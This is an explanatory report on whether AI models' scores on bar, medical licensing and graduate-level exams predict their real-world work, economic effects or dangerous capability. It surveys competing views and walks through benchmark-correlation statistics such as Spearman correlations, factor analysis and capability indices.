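# Do Human Credential Exams Predict the Economic Importance or the Danger of AI Systems?

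## What the exams are, and how AI systems have scored on them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. For several years, researchers and AI companies have been giving these models law and medical licensing exams, graduate school admission tests, and questions hard enough to stump people with doctorates in other fields. The best models now do well on most of them. Many people treat the results as evidence on broader questions, such as whether AI can do a lawyer's work, replace lawyers, or help someone cause serious harm.

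A credential exam is a test that people must pass to enter a profession or earn a degree. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. When researchers give the bar exam to a model, they are using a credential exam as a benchmark, and the score may not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

### The bar exam and the medical licensing exam

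Law graduates in much of the United States take the Uniform Bar Examination, a two-day test. On one day they have six hours to answer 200 multiple-choice questions on contracts, torts, evidence and four other subjects. On the other they write six essays and complete two drafting projects, according to SMU's *Uniform Bar Examination* guide for applicants. The multiple-choice questions count for 50% of the total score, the essays for 30% and the drafting for 20%, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*.

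The drafting part of the bar exam is the closest to a junior lawyer's daily work. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the exam, says candidates get 90 minutes per task to analyze facts, deal with any ethical problem and organize a piece of legal work in a realistic situation. This part makes up a fifth of the score.

Scores are on a 400-point scale, and each jurisdiction sets its own passing mark. In 2018 the marks ranged from 260 to 280, so a score of 265 passed in Minnesota and failed in New York. The examiners say they aim to test what every lawyer should be able to show before getting a license, but NCBE's *About the MBE* describes the multiple-choice part as only one of several measures that a board may use to judge competence. The NextGen exam was due to start in a few jurisdictions in July 2026 and replaces the old format in 2028.

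Doctors take the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three Steps. According to the 2021 USMLE bulletin, Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences. Step 2 CK has about 318 on the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision. Step 3, for doctors about to practice unsupervised, takes two days and has roughly 410 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer-based case simulations. Step 1 results are only pass or fail, while the later Steps also have a three-digit score (USMLE, 2024).

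AI researchers commonly use MedQA as a stand-in for this exam. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built it from 12,723 English-language questions from real and mock exams on the open web. They randomly deleted one wrong answer from each question, which left four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In a typical item, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, white blood cells in his urine and a negative culture, and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. The test-taker chooses among chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium. The question includes the trip, so the test-taker doesn't have to think of asking about it.

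MedQA has no case simulations and reports a percentage with no official pass mark, so a sentence like "the model passed the medical licensing exam" often leaves out how the test differed from the real exam. The best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly.

### Graduate-level question sets

Other tests look like exams, but researchers wrote or collected them to measure machines, and nobody needs to pass them to do anything. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Researchers checked the "Google-proof" part by making sure that doctoral candidates from other fields could not solve the questions, according to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. The hardest portion, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists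 score about 65% in their own field, and experts from other fields score 34%, according to CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*.

Humanity's Last Exam, which came later, has 2,500 questions from specialists in hundreds of disciplines. It was designed to stay difficult for leading models for as long as possible.

### The GPT-4 table of March 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 with a long table of exam results. It used recent public tests and purchased practice exams, and reported that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the problems in training. The *GPT-4* announcement put the model around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, a percentile that later work disputes, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. The sentence before, which received less attention, described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

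GPT-4's exam results were quite uneven. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* reports that it gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 on the law school admission test, 36 on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate admission test) and none on GRE writing. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

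The bar result came from the law professor Daniel Martin Katz, the researcher Michael Bommarito and Casetext, a legal AI company. Casetext had a stake in the outcome because it was already selling a product that ran on GPT-4. The team reported a total score of 297, above every passing mark of 2018. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and the same on the drafting tasks, and most jurisdictions treat 4 as a pass. The researchers said its output was "not completely free of errors", the ABA Journal reported.

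Enthusiasts claimed more than the scores showed. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, presented the result in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) as proof that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Casetext announced "a new age in the practice of law" in a statement carried by LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). Karen Sloan, reporting for Reuters, quoted the researchers as saying that such models can meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all US jurisdictions. If one accepts the score, that is true of the exam standard, but it leaves open what else the standard is useful for.

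Eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described current systems as "human-competitive at general tasks", citing two papers, one of them OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. It then asked whether to automate away all the jobs and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

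Others thought the table showed little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. They wanted studies of professionals doing their jobs with AI help instead. In November, Ma and Mandal (2023), at Stanford, still called the meaning of these passes an unanswered question, "The Big So What", in *Overcoming Turing*.

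### Where scores stand in late 2026

AI systems did poorly on the graduate-level question sets for a while, but now do well on most of them. GPQA Diamond is now saturated, meaning that the top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The *GPQA Diamond* page on There's AI For That lists six models from December 2025 to April 2026 with scores between 93.2% and 94.4%, a difference of two or three answers on a 198-question test. All six score nearly 30 points above the specialists.

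Humanity's Last Exam has challenged AI systems for longer, though scores depend heavily on the test conditions. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 46.9%, while AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists it at 54.7% with software tools. The highest score on the AI Stats page, also with tools, is 64.7%, from April 2026.

Testing firms have started to retire older exams. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models for buyers and developers, replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam in its main index with a refined 1,000-question version that carries a tenth of the total weight. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder offshoot of MMLU, as "legacy" evaluations. No bar exam or medical licensing exam appears among the current or retired tests. Developers have also turned to other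 tests. The launch announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

AI systems that score this high can still make odd mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

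The older medical question sets are now nearly too easy to distinguish the leading models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including some far smaller than the leading ones, and found a mean score of 78.4% on MedQA. The best score in 2020 was 36.7%. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of specialist-level questions, the mean was about 24%. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the 24% is a poor guide to what the best model of December 2026 would score.

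Some models still fail some licensing exams. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, July 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a freely downloadable model that runs on a single workstation. The test used 14 past exams from the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave to would-be reactor operators until 2021. Each exam has 50 four-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up. The unmodified model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams.

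The researchers then trained the model on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations from a stronger model, and let it look up passages in government handbooks. The best combination passed 8 of 14 papers. It averaged 80.23% on the seven papers for one reactor type but passed only three of them. On the seven papers for the other type, it averaged 79.31% and passed five. Scores were often close to the pass mark, so small differences could decide whether it passed a paper.

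Formatting may explain part of the low starting score. Hwang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not extract a letter from it, and Warner and colleagues had noticed in their medical tests that smaller models often give the right answer in a form the grader rejects. Even the eight passes fall well short of a license, since an operator must also pass a written exam on the particular plant and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues deliberately did not test the strongest models, because plant operators are often not allowed to send documents to an outside company's servers. A model that passes an exam may therefore not be one that a workplace can use.

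### From a score to a prediction

Professional exam designers tend to be unimpressed by scores alone. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* calls a test score by itself "totally meaningless" and argues that the inferences someone can draw from it are what matter.

A test's criterion is the real outcome it is supposed to predict. For the bar exam, an obvious criterion is the quality of a lawyer's work for clients. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts the criterion. Suppose senior partners grade the contracts that a few hundred new lawyers draft in their first year, without knowing anyone's bar score. The exam has predictive validity for drafting if the high scorers wrote better contracts, but not if the grades are unrelated to the scores, however hard the questions were.

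People draw two easily confused inferences from AI models' exam scores. The ranking inference is that a model with a higher score is a better model. A hospital makes this inference when it chooses a model because it scored higher than another on MedQA. OpenAI made it in 2023, when it used exams to show a difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that was hard to notice in casual conversation. The level inference is that a model with a human-level exam score can do the job at a human level. Illinois Tech made this inference when it took a model's passing the bar exam to mean that it could do legal tasks as well as people do.

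The ranking inference and the level inference can each hold without the other. Suppose a model that scores 80% on the bar exam drafts better wills than one that scores 60%, but a lawyer would have to rewrite both models' wills. The ranking inference then holds and the level inference fails. Testing the ranking inference requires exam scores and real-work scores for many models, while testing the level inference requires comparing a model's work with that of licensed people doing the same job.

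Exam scores are used in arguments about four outcomes: task performance (how well a model does a given piece of work), labor substitution (whether employers use AI in place of paid workers), dangerous capability (such as the ability to help someone make a weapon), and the timing of later AI progress. Each outcome has its own criterion, and evidence that exam scores predict one is not evidence that they predict another. A model might draft a good will without any law firm cutting staff, because a licensed lawyer still has to check the will and take responsibility for it. Similarly, extrapolating the rise in MedQA scores from 36.7% in 2020 could give an estimate of when models will answer every question correctly, but not of when they will treat patients.

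## Four views of what an exam pass shows

Most people in this debate accept that the models answer exam questions correctly, but they disagree about what this shows beyond the exam. OpenAI and some psychologists treat test scores as a measure of general ability. Critics argue that a test written for people loses its meaning when a machine takes it. Some benchmark builders, including a team at OpenAI, want to use tasks from paid work instead of exams. A few researchers think that organizations, law and habits shape AI's effects more than any ability a test could measure.

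### Exams as a gauge of general ability

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents GPT-4's exams as a test of how the model handles language "in more complex and nuanced scenarios". OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams. A law student usually spends weeks preparing for the bar exam, and wouldn't be expected to pass an advanced sommelier's theory test without separate study. GPT-4 scored 77% on that theory test and got top marks on Advanced Placement exams in biology, art history and macroeconomics. A system that does well on such unrelated exams without special training plausibly has some ability that they all draw on.

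OpenAI also tested GPT-4 before it was trained on human feedback, the step that turns a raw model into a helpful chatbot. That version did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so the ability seems to have come from the general training on text. On 5,214 user prompts, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. They therefore tended to prefer the model with the better exam scores, but this compares only two models.

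If exams measure general ability, models that score higher on them should be better at most things, though they can still be much better at some things than at others. GPT-4 was bad at competitive programming, but it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on spatial and memory tests. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among many test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in AI models and found that it explained 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models.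 Ilić and Gignac argue that such a factor would justify comparing models by a single overall score.

They treat generality as a pattern in which scores rise together, and they don't claim that the models have reached a human level. Among people, that pattern appears at every level of ability, and a collection of quite weak models could show it too. A general factor therefore supports the inference that a higher score marks a better model (the ranking inference), but not the inference that a human-level score means human-level work (the level inference).

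Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Their example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman pointed out that IBM had built that version of Watson to answer Jeopardy! questions, and that it would probably do poorly on reasoning tasks.

It matters why the scores rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that combines dozens of benchmarks into one capability index, describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores look about the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want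 them all.

A bar exam score means much more in the deep world, where a model that improves on the exam should also get better at negotiating a lease, even if nobody trained it to negotiate. In the contingent world, it gets better at negotiating only if the developer paid for that too. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent world. Part of its evidence is that Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and its Claude models turned out strong there but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialized training data. A clean test of something unusual could settle the question by showing whether models' scores follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

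The correlations may also be less useful in practice than they look. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a dataset that spans several years will show scores on different tests rising together. A hospital choosing among this month's models needs to know whether exam scores distinguish models of the same age. Some pairs of tests are also barely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a general factor, but also a correlation of 0.04 between one coding test and one test of hard general knowledge.

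### Tests written for people

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay for AI Snake Oil begins with contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. GPT-4 could solve easy programming problems from before its training cutoff but failed on newer ones, which suggested that it had memorized answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Even if OpenAI had removed every exact copy of the test questions, old exam questions in the training data could therefore raise the model's score more than its usefulness to a law firm.

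Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is said to measure. A person needs in-depth reasoning to answer the harder questions and uses the same reasoning at work. A model's training data usually includes something close to the question, so the model can answer with shallower reasoning. That may be enough for some jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble when a client asks about a new technology or last week's court decision, because the model has little similar text to draw on. They also think the bar exam overemphasizes subject knowledge, which is "precisely the thing that language models are good at".

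Exams also leave out what every human candidate already knows. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat the example that animals are born, live for a while and die, and that how long they live depends partly on the species and partly on luck. A biology exam won't ask about this because all the students know it. But someone running a biology lab or a barnyard needs to know it, and a high exam score is no evidence that a model does.

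Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the broadest version of the argument. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), she writes that any exam for people rests on two assumptions: that candidates haven't memorized vast amounts of text related to the questions, and that a candidate who gets one question right will get a very similar one right. A professor had given ChatGPT an A+ on a business school question. Mitchell gave it another question that tested the same concept in different words, and its answer was incoherent.

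Single failures like that go out of date quickly. A commenter under the AI Snake Oil essay tried one of Mitchell's prompts on GPT-4 and got the correct answer every time. But in June 2026, Mitchell still wrote in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that the puzzling, unhumanlike failures had not gone away as the systems improved. Among people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Mitchell thinks this doesn't hold for AI, and that however well the bar exam predicts human success, it may not predict a model's.

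If that is right, the evidence linking bar scores to lawyers' work doesn't apply to models, and researchers have to collect new evidence on whether models' scores predict their work. A test can lack construct validity and still predict something. Mitchell describes an image classifier that was highly accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often had a ruler in them. It would presumably do much worse in a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole. An exam score could similarly predict a model's performance on familiar legal work until the work changes.

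In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched". They noted that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. Narayanan told VentureBeat that language models were much more likely to augment professionals than to replace them.

### Tests taken from paid work

OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' view. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that academic tests are often a poor match for what people do at work. It describes a progression from the exam-style questions of MMLU, to tests of fixing software bugs and completing paid freelance programming projects, to a new benchmark, GDPval.

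GDPval is a work-sample test, a benchmark whose tasks come from paid work or imitate it. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, wrote tasks based on work they had done. A task takes a professional seven hours on average and can come with dozens of reference files. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's, without being told which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the person's in just under half of cases.

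A law firm would like a test that resembles legal work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use tests that resemble real work, which is that they can give earlier evidence of what AI can do than adoption rates or GDP figures. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so those figures are likely to lag behind AI's abilities. A test can provide this early evidence provided its tasks are close enough to the work.

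Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. AI has won many celebrated contests while its effect on economic output has stayed muted, which they call a "utility problem". They think the cause is largely a lack of good tests. Developers improve what they can measure, as they did with image recognition once researchers had the ImageNet dataset, but finance, law and manufacturing have had nothing comparable. The "last" in the name partly means that an agent that passes is supposed to be ready for sustained professional work. If models eventually saturate the benchmark, they would take that as a sign that AI can do the underlying work well enough for industry to adopt it. On the hardest tier, agents fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average.

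AI succeeded on half the tasks in one work-sample test but under 1% on the hardest part of another. Even when work-sample tests replace exams, results on whether AI can do professional work depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the scoring rule.

Agents' Last Exam also requires that a program can check the result, which affects what it measures. Sun and colleagues reject a task like "design a role-playing game with monsters" because nobody could score it objectively. They accept the task of reproducing an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. The rejected task sounds more like something a client would ask for.

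Professionals grade the work in GDPval, so taste can count, but the tasks arrive fully specified and the model gets one attempt. OpenAI notes that a lawyer, for example, may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and it grants that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks". It sees the missing parts as a reason to build more interactive tests. Mitchell says nearly the same about jobs in The Yale Review, but sees it as a reason to distrust predictions about jobs that are based on benchmarks of any kind.

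### Organizations, law and habits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast. But they think the speed of human and organizational change limits the pace of its effects more than capability does. Even if a model passed a perfect test of legal ability, they would not expect law firms to change quickly.

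Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains the delay. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide whether to use them, and then their use has to spread through whole sectors of the economy. Each stage can only go so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full process to take decades. A bar exam score comes from the beginning of this process. After that, someone has to build a product that a law firm can trust with client files, the firm has to change how it supervises and bills, and regulators have to allow it. Kapoor and colleagues mention existing bans on AI legal advice, which apply regardless of exam scores.

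Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as fixed. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to ask whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe.

They contrast this with a belief they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is a prominent example. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes his prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that he has more recently called sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year plausible, while warning that many people could struggle to find a meaningful economic role.

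Amodei's case depends on AI doing whole jobs. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes him describing AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", rather than a tool for analyzing data. If AI also plans the experiments and runs the lab, fewer steps have to wait for a person. He also considers limits, and proposes that people discuss "the marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He and Kapoor seem to disagree mostly about how much those shortages limit AI.

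Some economists support part of the argument. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share of income, while wages could rise or fall. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Their conclusion about production depends on full automation, and an exam pass is very weak evidence that AI can achieve that. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a threshold far above any licensing exam.

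In January 2026, The Yale Review reports, he also said that models "might be 6–12 months away" from doing everything software engineers do from start to finish, a forecast that is nearly due. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Multiple-choice exams are among the easiest tasks to check.

### Which views can be true together

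Mitchell's view that AI abilities are jagged is compatible with Ilić and Gignac's general factor, because models can rank in the same order on two tests even if they all do much worse on one of them. Suppose model A scores 95% on bar exam questions and 50% at finding the flaws in a client's contract, while model B scores 85% and 40%. Model A does better on both tests, as one would expect from a general factor, and both models do far worse on the contract than on the exam, as Mitchell would expect.

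Exams and work-sample tests can also be combined on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in its capability index, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and APEX-Agents, a test built from professional work. If one dimension determines scores on both, exam scores will rank models in about the right order for work, but measuring how good the best model is will still require the work-sample test.

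Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI can agree with Kapoor about the economy, too. They say that new technologies need regulatory, cultural and procedural changes before they spread. They want an early signal of economic effects, which is still useful if those effects come 20 years later.

Other disagreements are real. Sun and colleagues blame the muted economic effect largely on missing tests, while Kapoor and colleagues blame slow institutions. If models saturate Agents' Last Exam, rapid adoption by industry would suggest that Sun and colleagues are right, and firms carrying on much as before would suggest that Kapoor and colleagues are. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of exams also needs to be tested separately from their argument about institutions. A model could turn out to be excellent at legal work, which would count against what they wrote about exams in 2023, and law firms could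 still take decades to reorganize around it.

The table shows what each view implies for the evidence. Some entries, especially in the row on dangerous capability, follow from a view's arguments but do not appear in its holders' writing. In that row, "uplift" means how much more a person can accomplish with a model than without it. According to its launch announcement for GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to make the model misbehave. It did not rely on exam scores to judge the model's dangers. Amodei's position, which has no column, differs from the one in the last column mainly on jobs and forecasts, where he expects large effects within years of powerful AI.

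| | Exams gauge general ability | Human tests are invalid for machines | Tests should come from paid work | Institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model rankings** | Exams and real work put models in nearly the same order. | Exam order is a poor guide to order at work, above all where models have trained on similar questions. | Work-sample tests match the order at real work better than exams do. | No particular prediction. |
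| **Professional work** | Models with higher exam scores do better work, though perhaps still below a professional's level. | Models that pass make mistakes at work that a licensed person would not. | Models that pass exams still fail many work tasks, and the gap shrinks once developers can measure it. | Good test results bring small gains until organizations change how they work. |
| **Jobs** | No prediction without further assumptions about employers. | AI helps professionals far more often than it replaces them. | High scores on an occupation's tasks come before wide adoption in that occupation. | Employment changes slowly, and more slowly where law or licensing restricts AI. |
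| **Dangerous capability** | Uplift rises along with scores on knowledge tests. | Knowledge tests overstate uplift, because they leave out background skills that people take for granted. | Tests of the actual steps predict uplift better than question sets do. | The same capability does more or less harm depending on society's defenses. |
| **Forecasts** | Rising exam scores are a fair guide to progress in general. | Forecasts based on exam passes expect competent work too early. | Trends on work tasks give early warning of economic effects. | Economic effects trail capability by years or decades. |

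## Do exam scores and work scores rise together across models?

A law firm that chooses between two models by their bar exam scores relies on the ranking inference. Researchers can test this inference by correlating exam scores with work scores across many models.

Most of the studies below use the Spearman correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how similarly two measures rank the same items. The following example uses five invented models.

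| Model | Exam score | Work tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 75% | 2% |
| C | 88% | 5% |
| D | 93% | 9% |
| E | 96% | 14% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1. A firm that picks model E by its exam score gets the best worker of the five, so the ranking inference holds. But model E fails 86% of the work, so the level inference is badly wrong. A Spearman correlation can't show this because it uses only each model's rank, not how high the scores are.

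The rank correlation depends on S, the sum of the squared differences between each model's ranks on the two tests. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 - 6S / (n(n² - 1)). If D and E switched places on the work tasks, each would be one rank off, so S would be 2 and the correlation would be 1 - 12/120, or 0.9. Among five models, a correlation of 0.9 therefore means that one pair of neighbors is out of order.

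### Putting many tests on one scale

Ilić and Gignac derived their general factor for 591 models from similar correlations, but they used Pearson correlations, which are calculated from the scores themselves instead of ranks. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. Among people, the average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis explains such a pattern with an underlying factor, and each test's correlation with that factor is called its loading. If the factor is the only thing two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. The average of these squares over the 12 tests is the 66% reported earlier, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

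Part of the difference from people may come from test length. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions, and longer tests give steadier scores. On the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The sample also mixed models of very different sizes, and larger ones tended to score higher on the general factor (a Spearman correlation of 0.62). Including very weak models makes a high correlation more likely.

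All 12 tests were sets of questions on subjects such as school mathematics, history and clinical knowledge. Ilić and Gignac therefore showed that models that score higher on one exam tend to score higher on others, which is only part of what the law firm needs to know.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to build a single scale that can include both exams and work tests. Two models can be compared on this scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps updating.

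The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. It does not use a model's release date or the amount of computing power that went into it.

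Epoch AI's *Methodology* page sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

The five invented models fit this formula closely. If both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the work tasks are 50 points harder than the exam, a model that scores 88% on the exam should complete about 5% of the work, and one that scores 96% should complete about 14%. A single ability could therefore determine both scores completely even if the best model failed most of the work.

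Ho and colleagues used a single number for each model's abilities to see whether the simplest version would be informative, though they don't believe that one number really captures those abilities. They tested it against a measure from outside the index, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, had measured time horizons on software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked its predictions on the rest.

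R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains. The index had an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75 on its own, although none of its questions involves writing software. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The test that looks most like the work therefore did not predict it best, though the number of models was small and the exact order of the benchmarks could easily change.

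### Work tests on a public leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic tests miss. The data came from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Each entry is a configuration, a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Of the 548 configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

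Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic. One was GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks that professionals do. In two others, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model uses software tools to deal with a simulated customer. In the fourth, Terminal-Bench v2.1, a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. The other eight included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, and tests of scientific coding and instruction following.

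The Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79, and every pair correlated positively, including GPQA Diamond and GDPval. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. One would expect a much larger difference if doing work and answering exam questions were separate abilities.

Zhu also ran a formal check, using a rule chosen before seeing the data. A factor passes only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random numbers. The first factor scored 9.53, against 1.79 for random numbers, and the second scored 0.91, against 1.57. Only the first passed, so by this rule the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

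Work and exam scores may partly separate, as critics of exams would predict. When Zhu removed the effect of release date and forced the analysis to use three factors, GDPval had a loading of 0.84 on a factor for agent-like work and 0.13 on one for academic knowledge, while GPQA Diamond had loadings of 0.01 and 0.95. This pattern needs to be checked on new data because the factors correlate with each other, the loadings are imprecise, and the extra factors did not meet Zhu's own rule for keeping them.

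In a second test, Zhu used the average of the other eleven benchmarks to predict scores on each economic benchmark, for configurations left out of the fitting. The predictions explained 77% of the variation on average.

That figure does not isolate how well exams predict work, because when Zhu hid GDPval, the average still contained the three other economic benchmarks. It also contained Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding although it comes from the same family as one of the economic tests. A cleaner test would hide all the economic benchmarks together and predict them from academic scores alone. Zhu calls this test sharper but did not run it.

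Replacing the average with three factors raised the explained variation to 81%. Explained variation also rose for the academic benchmarks, which suggests that one number misses something about models in general, not only about their work. The gain depended on the statistical method. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors explained less variation than the average did.

Even a good index predicts some models' performance poorly. In the analysis of GDPval, Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off did clearly better than its other scores predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick did worse, so a firm choosing by predicted score would have overrated them.

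### How release dates raise correlations

Epoch AI warned that scores on different tests can rise together because newer models do better on all of them. In Zhu's data, release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in economic benchmark scores.

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two measures would correlate if a third were held constant. For example, two tests might correlate at 0.79, Zhu's average, and each might correlate at 0.7 with release date. The 0.7 is realistic because a linear fit on release date explained 47.7% of the variation in Zhu's first factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 (the square root of 0.477).

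The partial correlation between the two tests, controlling for date, is (r - r₁r₂) / √((1 - r₁²)(1 - r₂²)), where r is the correlation between the tests and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with date. Here r is 0.79 and both r₁ and r₂ are 0.7, so the partial correlation is (0.79 - 0.49) / (1 - 0.49) = 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For these tests, that share falls from 62% to 35% after controlling for date.

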